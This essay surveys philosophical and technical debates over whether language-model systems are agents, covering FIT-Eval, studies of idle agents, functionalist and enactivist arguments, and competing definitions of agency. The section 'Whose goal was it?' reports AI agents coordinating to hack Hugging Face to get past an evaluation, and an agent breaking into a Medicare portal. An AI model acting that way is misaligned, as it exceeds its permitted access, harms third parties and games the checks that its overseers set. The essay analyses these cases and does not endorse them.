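A proposal from Stanford's CodeX centre for legal informatics is meant to help decide how closely people should oversee an AI system. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a protocol called FIT-Eval, after their Functional Intentionality Test. They don't claim that a system with a high score is conscious or has intentions in the full sense. An evaluator scores its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

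- **Purpose:** whether it keeps to a goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it.
- **Foresight:** whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions, including delayed ones.
- **Volition:** whether it starts subtasks or uses tools without being told to.
- **Temporal commitment:** whether it returns to a plan after an interruption.
- **Coherence:** whether its steps fit together and match the reasons it gives for them.

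The overall score is the average of the five:

FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Levels 1, 2 and 3 start at scores of 1, 2 and 3, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari describe systems at the top two levels as pursuing goals persistently, with foresight and self-direction. They recommend stronger safeguards for these systems, such as having a human approve important actions.

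The average can hide a low score on volition, the dimension that matters most for initiative. A system that scored 4 on everything except volition, where it scored 0, would average 3.2 and be placed at level 3, among the self-directed systems. Yet by definition, a volition score of 0 means that the system does nothing without a prompt. The volition score also combines two of the meanings of "on its own", choosing the means and starting without a request. A coding agent that receives a vague request and decides to run some tests has done only the first.

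Chiappetta and Mahari describe FIT-Eval as a measurement proposal that has not been validated. They haven't used it to test a real system. Their only example is an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, which they score at about 3. Evaluators would still have to design tasks for each field and show that different raters give similar scores.

### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested this more directly by running language models without giving them a task. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google each had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the software restarted the model with a record of what it had written before. The model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't act on anything outside the system.

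The runs followed three patterns. In seven, the model gave itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find food, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would steer ants away from bad routes, and turned the idea into an algorithm. The model wrote a program to test the algorithm and found four bugs by reading the code, which it had no way to run. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. In the other seven, the model wrote philosophy, mostly about its own nature.

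GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. Every model received the same basic instructions, so these differences must come partly from the models. Szeider attributes them to training, not to self-awareness. Each model had only three short runs, and most models' settings allowed little randomness, so the consistency may be less impressive than it looks. But Grok 4 did something different each time, even with its randomness set to zero.

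The experiment provides less evidence about whether the models would start anything by themselves. The software restarted them after every cycle, as a timer would. According to their instructions, they were designed for "continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore", so they were following instructions when they chose a project. The instructions also described the models as existing in cycles, which may have encouraged them to write about their own existence. Szeider could have tested the wording's effect by changing it, for example by telling the models they were free to stop, and checking whether the same patterns appeared.

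In the study, no model requested more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring about these models in this setting, but a system with no useful way to act on the world has few chances to show that it has goals of its own. The study shows that a model without a task still has its own tendencies, which could affect what an agent does when it has no instructions left to follow.

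### Whose goal was it?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, aiming to get past a common test of hacking ability.

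Levine writes that hundreds of the agents adopted the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from any human. Whether the goal belonged to the machines depends on which goal and which agents we mean.

An agent that joins an attack because another agent proposed it is responding to a request, not acting on its own initiative. The request came from software instead of a person, which matters for deciding whom to blame but doesn't mean the agent showed more initiative. Similarly, a new employee who follows a colleague's bad suggestion didn't come up with the idea, but may still be responsible for going along with it. We could also ask whether the agent would have refused a different suggestion.

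The agent that first proposed the attack has a better claim to initiative, if no human suggested it. But people gave the agents an evaluation, and attacking Hugging Face may have been a way to get past it. In that case the agent chose the means, as did the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, but the final goal still came from people. The same is true if we treat all the agents as one system, because people set the evaluation even though nobody outside the system asked for the attack.

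To show that the agents had formed a new final goal, we would need to know what they would have done if the attack could no longer help them with the evaluation. If they would have stopped on learning this, hacking the site was only a means of doing better on the evaluation. If they would have carried on and found new ways in when the old ones failed, the goal would look much more like their own. The number of agents doesn't help answer this, because one agent with a persuasive message could have recruited all the others.

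## Are language-model agents agents in the philosophers' sense?

Asking whether a goal was an AI agent's own assumes that the agent can have goals in the way a person does, and many philosophers doubt this. They usually start with a healthy adult, who can obviously act, and ask which of her movements are actions. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that with a machine we first have to ask whether it can act at all.

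In the standard theory, a system acts when its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour in the right way. Much of the debate is therefore about whether a machine can have beliefs and desires.

### Beliefs in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some machines already have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, in which every resident is a language-model agent. Each resident has a file of English sentences recording what it has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. The software passes the relevant sentences to a language model, which writes what the resident does next. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting everyone, asked what they would like to do there, and changed its plans to suit them.

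The argument that this resident acts for reasons has five steps:

1. A state is a belief or a desire if it has the right content and plays the right part in producing behaviour.
2. Sentences in the resident's file have such content and play that part.
3. So the resident has beliefs and desires.
4. A system acts for reasons if its beliefs and desires cause its behaviour in the right way.
5. So, if the causes work in the right way here, the resident acts for reasons.

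Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the first three steps, and the standard theory supplies the other two. The first step defines mental states by what they do, a view called functionalism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test the file against a demanding account by Jerry Fodor, in which a belief must be capable of being true or false, must cause things, and must mostly behave as common sense says beliefs do. They think the sentences in the file pass, and so also count as beliefs on less demanding accounts, such as Dennett's.

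The accounts that might exclude the resident all involve consciousness. On one of them, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could do her duty without any pleasure, and that we could know aliens had beliefs while still unsure whether they were conscious. The alien example is weaker than it looks, since we might be confident about the aliens' beliefs only because we had assumed they were conscious.

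The second step also has a difficulty, because "You want to give a party" could equally be a record of a desire or an instruction. A caterer can follow a note that says "party for thirty on Friday" without wanting a party. The Smallville sentence did more than such a note, since it combined with what the resident learned about its neighbours to produce new plans. But a written goal doesn't always guide an agent, and some coding agents have drifted from theirs.

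Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find coding agents striking evidence of beliefs and plans but leave the question open. Their main worry is that a small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does. One reply is that each session produces a separate agent, so the goals in a chess session needn't match those in a poetry session. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the variation. Almost any answer would fit a goal that broad, so this reply needs independent evidence. *AI Wellbeing*, a separate paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that several measures of what models find good or bad agree more closely in larger models. This suggests that some preferences become more stable with size, though not that a single goal explains all of a model's behavior.

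### Goals from training

Butlin looks at a system's history instead of its present states, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A system has goals if it learned to do things because they lead to more reward later.
2. Developers can train a coding agent in this way by rewarding it for completing tasks with several steps.
3. So a coding agent can have goals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers give a coding agent one point for each bug it fixes. In 100 practice tasks it runs the tests first and fixes 80 bugs. In another 100 it edits the code straight away and fixes 30. Running the tests earns no points, but tasks that begin with it earn 0.8 points on average instead of 0.3. Training on these averages makes the agent more likely to run the tests first, because the results help it fix bugs. Butlin thinks this kind of learning is enough for agency, even if the system never explicitly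 predicts where each step will lead.

A model trained only to predict the next word fails Butlin's test. Its predictions during training don't affect the text it receives next, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of a later result. Whether a coding agent passes therefore depends on how its developers trained it.

Butlin's conclusion is also limited to a basic kind of agency. Butlin says the account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A coding agent could have goals in Butlin's sense and still not act for reasons.

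### Agency in five dimensions

Dung's account in *Understanding Artificial Agency* allows a machine to be an agent in some respects and not others. Its five dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (the ability to affect the world without help), planning and intentionality. Intentionality comes closest to what most philosophers mean by agency. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can consider its own reasons and endorse or revise them.

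One system has more agency than another only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. A cat and a coding agent may not be comparable in this way, because the cat acts without being asked while the coding agent can carry out a longer plan.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object to leaving the matter there. We rely on machines but trust agents, they argue, so we need to know which we are dealing with. They would count a system as an agent only if what it does reflects what it has itself experienced and learned over time. They concluded that the language models of 2024 were not agents, but thought that adding a memory like the one in Smallville could help.

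Their point about trust is compatible with agency coming in degrees. Doctors measure blood pressure on a scale and still pick a level at which to prescribe drugs. The right level depends on what the treatment is for, and we might likewise require more of a system before blaming it than before giving it a long task. We also can't tell from Dung's dimensions whether a coding agent acts for reasons, since it could score high on the other four and have no intentionality.

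### Does an agent have to maintain itself?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not agents. They use the three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues had earlier applied to bacteria:

1. An agent maintains itself, generates its own norms, and is the source of its activity.
2. A language model does not maintain itself or generate its own norms, and is at most partly the source of its activity.
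3. So a language model is not an agent.

ChatGPT's output does not help keep it in existence. People chose the measure of error used to train it, and it does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and loops make a model more of a source of activity, because it can write text that guides its own next step. They also accept that functionalists can comfortably call such systems agents. The main disagreement is therefore about the first premise.

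Part of their evidence for the second premise is out of date. They wrote that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. The coding agent in the shop learned from a failed test that its first edit was wrong, and corrected it without another request. But they could reply that the mistake was bad for the shop and made no difference to the agent.

A common reply is that human goals come from outside too. Evolution gave us hunger, and our parents and teachers gave us many of our ambitions. If goals from outside didn't count, no human would be an agent. Butlin supports part of this reply by arguing that natural selection and learning can both create standards by which a thing succeeds or fails. Dung argues that a theory of agency shouldn't exclude systems just because they were designed.

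This defeats the simple objection that people gave the machine its goals. But Barandiaran and Almendros also care about what keeps a goal going. They think a person is partly a network of habits, which survive because the person keeps exercising them. A woman may have taken up the violin because her parents insisted, but now she practises because she thinks of herself as a violinist. If she stopped, both the habit and the identity would fade. A coding agent whose weights no longer change will approach its next bug the same way, whether or not it fixed the last one.

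An agent that keeps notes on its work and uses them to decide how to work next time is closer to the violinist. Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains his agency by writing himself notes. If notes can restore his agency, they might also give a model some. Barandiaran and Almendros could answer that the man still has a living body and a lifetime of habits. But they would then need to explain why a body and habits matter for acting on a reason, and a functionalist will deny that they do.

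Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks" rather than an agent, because it brings human writing into conversation without having purposes of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that comparing models to libraries runs into a problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing. For example, a coding agent may write a function, name it, and use the name later. No earlier author could have been referring to that function, so it is hard to see how the name could get its meaning from existing human writing.

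### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to watch herself do it. She can also answer the question "Why?" A woman walking to the station can say that she is catching a train, and she doesn't work this out by noticing which way her feet are going. Wong writes that most philosophers of action accept the "Why?" question as a test of intentional action, including those who think reasons are causes. Applied to machines, it gives this argument:

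1. A system acts intentionally only if it knows, in this direct way, what it is doing and why.
2. A language model's account of what it is doing is more generated text, and needn't reflect what is driving its behaviour.
3. So we have no good reason to think that it acts intentionally.

Some evidence supports the second premise, since models' stated plans to explore poorly predict what they then do.

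Anscombe's own work suggests a reply. She argued that if a man's shopping doesn't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought and not in the list. Similarly, a model that says it will check something again and then doesn't may have had an intention and failed to carry it out. This defence works for occasional lapses, but not if what the model says rarely matches what it does.

Coding agents may do better because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, they often write a plan and then follow it. To test whether the plan guides the work, researchers could secretly change one step and see whether the agent's actions change. A follower of Anscombe might still object that an agent reading its own plan is learning what it intends by observation, like a man consulting his diary. But people who think aloud also hear their own words, so the objection depends on whether the agent is discovering a plan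 or still making one.

### Playing a character

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a form of make-believe. This suggests an objection to taking what a coding agent writes at face value:

1. A language model can continue a text as almost any character.
2. When it writes "I'll fix the bug", it expresses the intention of the character it is playing.
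3. A made-up character has no real intentions.
4. So the sentence is no evidence that anything intends to fix the bug.

But playing a role doesn't rule out performing an action. If an actor playing a pickpocket takes a real wallet from someone in the front row, he has stolen it. A coding agent playing a helpful programmer likewise changes a real file. The comparison is imperfect because the actor has intentions apart from the role, and the model may have none.

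In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reject the third premise for characters in conversations with language models. Following Dennett, they hold that a character has beliefs if attributing them is the most efficient way to predict what happens. They compare these characters with those in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, where one friend plays a ruthless queen and the other a bard. We could predict much of the game from what the queen wants, but explaining it by the players' own minds is simpler and more reliable, so we needn't count the queen as having a mind. Keeling and Street think no such simpler explanation is available for the language model's character.

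They may be right about current models, but their conclusion depends on what researchers find. If a model turned out to have stable goals of its own that explained all its characters, the characters would be in the same position as the queen.

At least some characters are also less fleeting than the first premise suggests, because they are lasting tendencies that training can change. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes cases in which developers trained a model to write insecure code and it then behaved like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also linked characters to particular patterns in a model's internal activity.

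### Three copies of one task

Anyone who thinks a coding agent is an agent has to decide which thing is the agent. Suppose the programmer runs three copies of it on the empty-basket bug at once, each with its own version of the shop's code. Copy A discovers that the special-offers page treats a price of zero as a giveaway, so its fix returns no price. Copy B never opens that page, and its fix returns zero. Copy C runs out of time while still reading. The programmer keeps A's fix.

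| What the agent might be | How many agents worked on the bug? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | One | The weights don't change during the task, and A knows something that B doesn't |
| The hardware | No clear number | Several computers may share one copy's work, and one computer may serve all three |
| One running conversation | Three | If the company switches models partway, one conversation contains two agents |
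| The character | One if the copies share it, three if each has its own | We need a way to tell when two characters are the same |
| The model with its tools and memory | Three | It is unclear which files and programs are part of the agent |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini choose the last of these. They compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but isn't the whole person. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) similarly treats the prompt as part of a language-model agent.

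In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favors the view that we talk to a conversation thread, which can continue even if a different model takes over. He calls what we talk to a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", which lets him discuss its behavior without assuming it has a mind.

Jonathan Birch thinks no such lasting thing exists. One step of a conversation may run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, and he argues that only the written record connects them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that when a model processes a word, it also draws on results it calculated for earlier words. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 such links to the first hundred pieces of text, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that a model can recalculate all those numbers from the record, so the text and the weights contain everything that connects the steps.

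Different answers may suit different purposes. If only copy B makes a mistake, the programmer can discard B's work. If all three leave out the same security check, the developers probably need to change the weights or the shared instructions. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that there may be no single, clearly correct answer.

The choice affects the earlier arguments too. Barandiaran and Almendros mostly discuss a model that responds to prompts, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a model with a memory and a planning routine. It could be that language models are not agents but some systems built from them are.

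### What further evidence could settle

Experiments could show whether a coding agent's written plan guides its work, whether its goals survive a change of wording, and whether three copies share one character. They could also test whether an agent works out what would happen if it acted differently, the ability that *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats as essential to agency. Developers could settle some questions about learned goals by publishing how they trained their agents.

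Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had all this information. Suppose one coding agent learns to fix bugs by earning rewards over whole tasks, and a second learns to make the same moves by imitating records of the first, one step at a time. Developers already do something similar. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained smaller models on reasoning written by a large one.

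If the two systems' inner states play the same roles, a functionalist has to treat them alike. Butlin would say the first has goals and the second doesn't, because the second learned to copy each step rather than to choose it for its results. Barandiaran and Almendros would call neither an agent, because neither maintains itself. All of them could agree about how both systems were trained, how they work and what they will do next.

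## Why is there no agreed definition of agency?

Agency may have no agreed definition because people in different fields ask different questions and need different concepts to answer them. Another possible explanation is that people must make certain choices before they can judge whether a system is an agent, and they choose differently. A third is that the word attracts attention and money, which gives people a reason to stretch it.

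### Different fields, different questions

Fields define agency differently because they need to answer different questions. When a hotel refuses to pay for 200 chairs, a court needs to know whether the purchasing manager had authority to order them. A psychologist watching a rat press a lever needs to know whether it does so because it wants the pellets. The psychologist's test wouldn't help the court, because a manager with authority binds the hotel even when ordering chairs out of habit. Each field can safely keep its own definition as long as nobody applies one field's conclusions to the other.

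*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI researchers also tend to require less of an agent than people who study humans do. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels. It finds that most researchers who use Dennett's intentional stance begin at level 1 and work towards level 4, while philosophers who discuss morality and free will usually assume level 4 from the start.

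People who ask the same question about agency often disagree, so differences in their questions can't fully explain the lack of an agreed definition. Butlin asks much the same question about language models as Barandiaran and Almendros do, but gives a different answer. AI researchers also disagree among themselves. Lassiter and Bent quote a 2026 textbook that describes agents as software capable of perception, autonomous decisions and "network optimization". A research article from the same year describes them as autonomous systems that complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. A program that tidies one person's photographs and never deals with a network or another agent fits neither description well.

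### Four choices an observer has to make

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that we can judge a system's agency only relative to a "reference frame". They divide the account that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde based on bacteria into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that the observer has to make a choice about each condition before checking whether the system meets it.

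It is not always clear where an agent ends and its environment begins. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We may want to count the stick as part of her if she is using it to feel her way, but not if she is examining it. Similarly, when a learning program uses a neural network to process what it observes, we can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. The computer scientist Nan Jiang showed that this choice can change which policy is best for the agent.

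**Source of action.** A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't. To test for this difference, we have to decide which causes to include in our description. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their causal test for agents depends on this choice of variables.

**Goal.** We can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. To rule out such goals, we need a principle that separates meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and we can't find that principle in the rock's behaviour.

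**Adaptation.** The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program with a fixed rule looks adaptive if it responds differently to different inputs, even though it always responds to the same input in the same way.

These choices can change the verdict on a thermostat. The table applies two possible frames to the same working device:

| Choice | Frame A | Frame B |
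|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The sensor, switch and temperature setting are all inside | The sensor and switch are inside, but the setting is outside |
| Variables | Room temperature, switch and heater, so the thermostat is the source of the heating | Also the owner's choice of setting and the designer's choice of rule, so the source lies outside |
| What counts as a goal | Any outcome that helps us predict the device, such as a room at 20 degrees | Only an outcome that the device can choose or revise, so it has none |
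| What counts as adaptation | Any change of output in response to an input, so it adapts | Only a change in the rule itself, so it doesn't |
| Is the thermostat an agent? | Yes | No |

An agent has to meet all four conditions, so a different choice about just one of them can change whether a system counts as an agent. Miehling and colleagues, for example, exclude the thermostat because it has no model of what its actions achieve and cannot adjust if the effects of those actions change. Their standard for adaptation is close to the one in frame B.

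### Arbitrary or only relative?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame "arbitrary". A critic could object that if an observer can turn a thermostat into an agent by choosing a different frame, we seem to learn only about the observer when they call it an agent.

A defender of the view that agency depends on a frame of reference could compare it with velocity. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both statements are true, and anyone who measures her speed relative to the track will get the same number. Agency seems to work in a similar way, in that once the observer has chosen a frame, the device's behaviour determines whether it is an agent. A broken thermostat that always gives the same output is not an agent even in frame A, because its output no longer responds to any input.

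Physicists can also convert a velocity from one frame to another, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a similar conversion between two ways of drawing an agent's boundary. The paper studies a common kind of learning program with two parts, a critic and an actor. The critic tries to predict accurately the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, although the whole program seems to. For a simple version that makes one decision, the paper proves that we can replace the description of two agents with a description of one agent that maximises reward. It also gives rules for translating changes in the parts into changes in the whole, so that both descriptions give the same predictions.

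Predictive accuracy is also a reason to prefer some frames to others. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Citizens could benefit from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed the changes would have no effect.

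| How each country votes | Error of the baseline | Error when countries are agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for the cost their votes impose on others | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median vote | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

Treating a country as an agent worked well under the first two voting rules and failed under the third, probably because a country has no steady preference when its policy depends on who is drawn. The baseline was easy to beat, and the simulation was not meant to be realistic. But the observer treated the countries as agents in all three cases, and only the voting rule determined whether this helped.

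Jørgensen and colleagues also deal with empty goals that any behaviour would satisfy. They call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy changes in some circumstances. They prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' policies never respond to anything.

The comparison with velocity is limited because physicists can say exactly what a frame is, while Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition nor a formal proof of their claim. Only some of their four choices resemble a physicist's frame. Two people who draw different boundaries may be describing the same system from different positions, but two people who disagree about whether adaptation requires a change of rule mean different things by "adaptation".

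Frame-dependence can't fully explain why nobody agrees on a definition of agency, because physicists agree on the definition of velocity even though velocity is relative. For frame-dependence to cause disagreement, people would also have to lack an agreed way of choosing a frame, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. In practice, the choice often depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who wants to keep a room warm has good reason to use frame A, while a court deciding who should pay for frozen pipes needs a frame that includes the owner and the designer.

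### Attention and money

A company can win customers by calling its product an agent, and a researcher may win readers or funding. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, suggest that marketing may be one reason people describe language models as agents, but they offer no direct evidence of anyone's motives.

Companies' wide use of the word is better documented. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products marketed to the general public as AI agents. Some operated other software, some produced things such as slides or apps, and some did research or made recommendations. Shome and colleagues warn that products sold as agents may not fully have any of the properties that researchers associate with agents, such as acting on an environment instead of only producing text. But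 they analysed advertising claims and did not test all the products, so they can't say how many fell short.

Commercial interest helps explain why sellers relabel old software and why the word "agent" keeps spreading to new products. It is less useful for explaining why specialists can't agree on whether a thermostat is an agent, and it doesn't explain the older disagreements, since Davidson and Frankfurt weren't selling products. A 1999 textbook edited by Gerhard Weiss, which Bent quotes, already said that there was "no universally accepted definition of the term agent". By then consultants had forecast a large market for software agents, so money may have played some part even in the 1990s.

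### What the confusion costs

Bent gives the example of two papers from the same AI conference. In one, researchers connected several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, researchers used reinforcement learning to train programs to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. Both papers are about "agents", but comparing their results would be meaningless.

The lack of an agreed definition is an especially serious problem for benchmarks, because their designers have to decide what an agent should be able to do. Lassiter and Bent note that researchers may use "agent" for a system that calls tools, one that pursues a long task independently, or one that changes its behaviour over time. A test of tool use is weak evidence of whether a system learns from experience, so two benchmarks for "agents" can rank the same systems differently without either being wrong.

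Users can also misjudge what an agent will do. Shome and colleagues watched 31 people who had never used AI agents try two, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a talk, or worked out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They mostly succeeded, partly because the researchers had chosen easy tasks, and most praised the agents.

But many participants didn't know how much an agent would do with a request. Shome and colleagues call the result "prompt gambling", in which people hesitate to send a request because it might set off a lot of unwanted work. Some typed only the first step of a job, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long, detailed instructions because they thought everything depended on getting the first message right.

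Operator also confused people by asking them to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, so many people didn't realise anything had gone wrong.

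Lassiter and Bent cite this study as evidence that unclear definitions affect what users expect. That is plausible, but Shome and colleagues didn't test it. They had no comparison group using a chatbot and didn't vary what participants were told about agents. Even a perfect definition of "agent" would not have explained what Operator's takeover request meant. To measure the effect of the word, researchers could give two groups the same product, call it an agent for one group and a program for the other, and compare what each group expects it to do.

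### Minimum requirements

Bent's solution is to redefine the term for AI. A system would have to meet three requirements to count as an agent:

- It changes its environment in lasting ways that others can observe or measure.
- It pursues goals through plans with several steps, and adapts those goals to its circumstances.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment, and remembers it from one interaction to the next.

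Bent then rates each agent as "threshold", "intermediate" or "advanced" on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (how well it uses memory to operate consistently over time). A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies as an agent. It reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence because it works alone and remembers its map, but it reaches only the threshold level for interaction and goals, and it is weakest on learning.

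The main objection is that these requirements exclude systems that AI researchers have long called agents. Franklin and Graesser counted a thermostat as an agent in 1996, but it fails Bent's test because it makes no plans. The requirements also exclude a whole tradition in robotics, including the robots Rodney Brooks began building in the 1980s, which had no internal model of the world and responded directly to what they sensed. Lassiter and Bent list this "reactive" design as one of three common kinds of agent architecture, although Bent's requirements rule out purely reactive systems.

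Bent replies that the word has become so broad that it now hinders research, and offers the framework as a tool researchers can adopt where it helps. Even so, the requirements are hard to apply consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which answer questions from a fixed store of rules, partly because they can't learn. But the vacuum can't improve with experience either, and learning isn't one of the three requirements.

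The coding agent that fixed the shop's website is also hard to classify. It remembered every test and edit while it worked, but suppose it starts the next job with an empty record. It then remembers from one interaction to the next if an interaction is a single command, but not if it is a whole job. Abel and colleagues call this kind of choice part of a frame, so anyone who defines agency by a list of requirements still has to state a frame.

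Lassiter and Bent have since built the Agent Compendium, an online collection of metrics and benchmarks arranged under Bent's five dimensions. One metric, for prompt robustness, divides an agent's success rate on reworded instructions by its success rate on the original ones. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks with the original instructions and 72 with reworded ones that mean the same thing, it scores 72/80, or 0.9. A metric for autonomy counts how often a supervisor has to step in. Researchers who report such figures make their work easier to compare, whether or not they agree on what an agent is.

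Some of the metrics are only loosely connected to agency. Lassiter and Bent list the computing cost of each completed task under both learning and goal-directed behaviour, but making a system cheaper to run doesn't make it more of an agent. They acknowledge that other measures are missing. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality depends on how many tasks a system has "mastered", but doesn't specify how well the system must do a task for it to count.

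### A profile instead of a definition

Chai and Railton avoid the argument over which systems count as agents by describing each system with a profile of seven capacities, such as planning, learning and autonomy. They chose these seven because they work together. A system needs to represent its options and have a goal before it can form expectations about which option will serve the goal best, and it needs those expectations before it can learn from being wrong. Chai and Railton suggest that different types of agent may correspond to clusters of similar profiles, which researchers could look for without first agreeing on a definition.

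People often need a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is an agent, even when they judge agency by properties that come in degrees. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents already in use, declines to propose a new definition of agency and relies on such properties. But it still had to decide which products to include, so it accepted only those that met all its criteria for agency, at least one for impact, and all its criteria for whether a product was practical to study.

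Chai and Railton also write that not all systems are agents. Their speck of dust is easy to exclude because it has none of the seven capacities. Image classifiers are harder to exclude because they represent what is in a picture and learned to do so from their errors. Chai and Railton note that people usually leave them out, like AlphaFold, because they take no action. This suggests that acting on the world is a requirement for agency, not just one more capacity that systems have to varying degrees.

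Supporters of profiles can accept that people need cut-offs but insist that each one should serve a stated purpose. The compilers of an index need to know which products to study, while a safety regulator needs to know which ones to inspect. They can use the same profile and draw the line in different places without having to claim they have found the true boundary of agency.

### Doing without agents

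Gardner and Baulin want AI researchers to stop organising their field around agents. They argue that the idea of an agent comes from how people understand themselves, and that it may keep researchers from noticing other forms of intelligence. For example, ants following simple local rules can solve problems together with no central controller. They point out that a computer running a language model is transforming large arrays of numbers, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add no mathematical precision. They would rather study how whole systems behave and model the world, and how physical materials can compute.

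However, a more precise description isn't always more useful. As with Dennett's chess computer, the quickest way to predict what a coding agent will do after a failed test is to assume it is trying to make the test pass. Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation shows that treating countries as agents has the same advantage, at least under some voting rules. Gardner and Baulin accept that talk of agents can be a useful shortcut and warn against abandoning it before researchers have thoroughly tested the alternatives.

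Their replacement terms aren't much clearer. They call a system "agentic" if it gives the impression of agency, and "agential" if it produces and maintains itself, which they think only living things currently do. They admit that it is hard to say where an agential system begins and ends, which is the boundary problem again. The two words are also so similar that they could easily cause new confusion.

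Miehling and colleagues propose a milder change. They keep the idea of an agent but want researchers to study the larger system of agents, people and surroundings, because simple agents may together do things that none of them could do alone. This approach still requires a concept of agency. If researchers find that ten simple programs behave like one capable agent, they have to decide whether the group is an agent and what would count as evidence.
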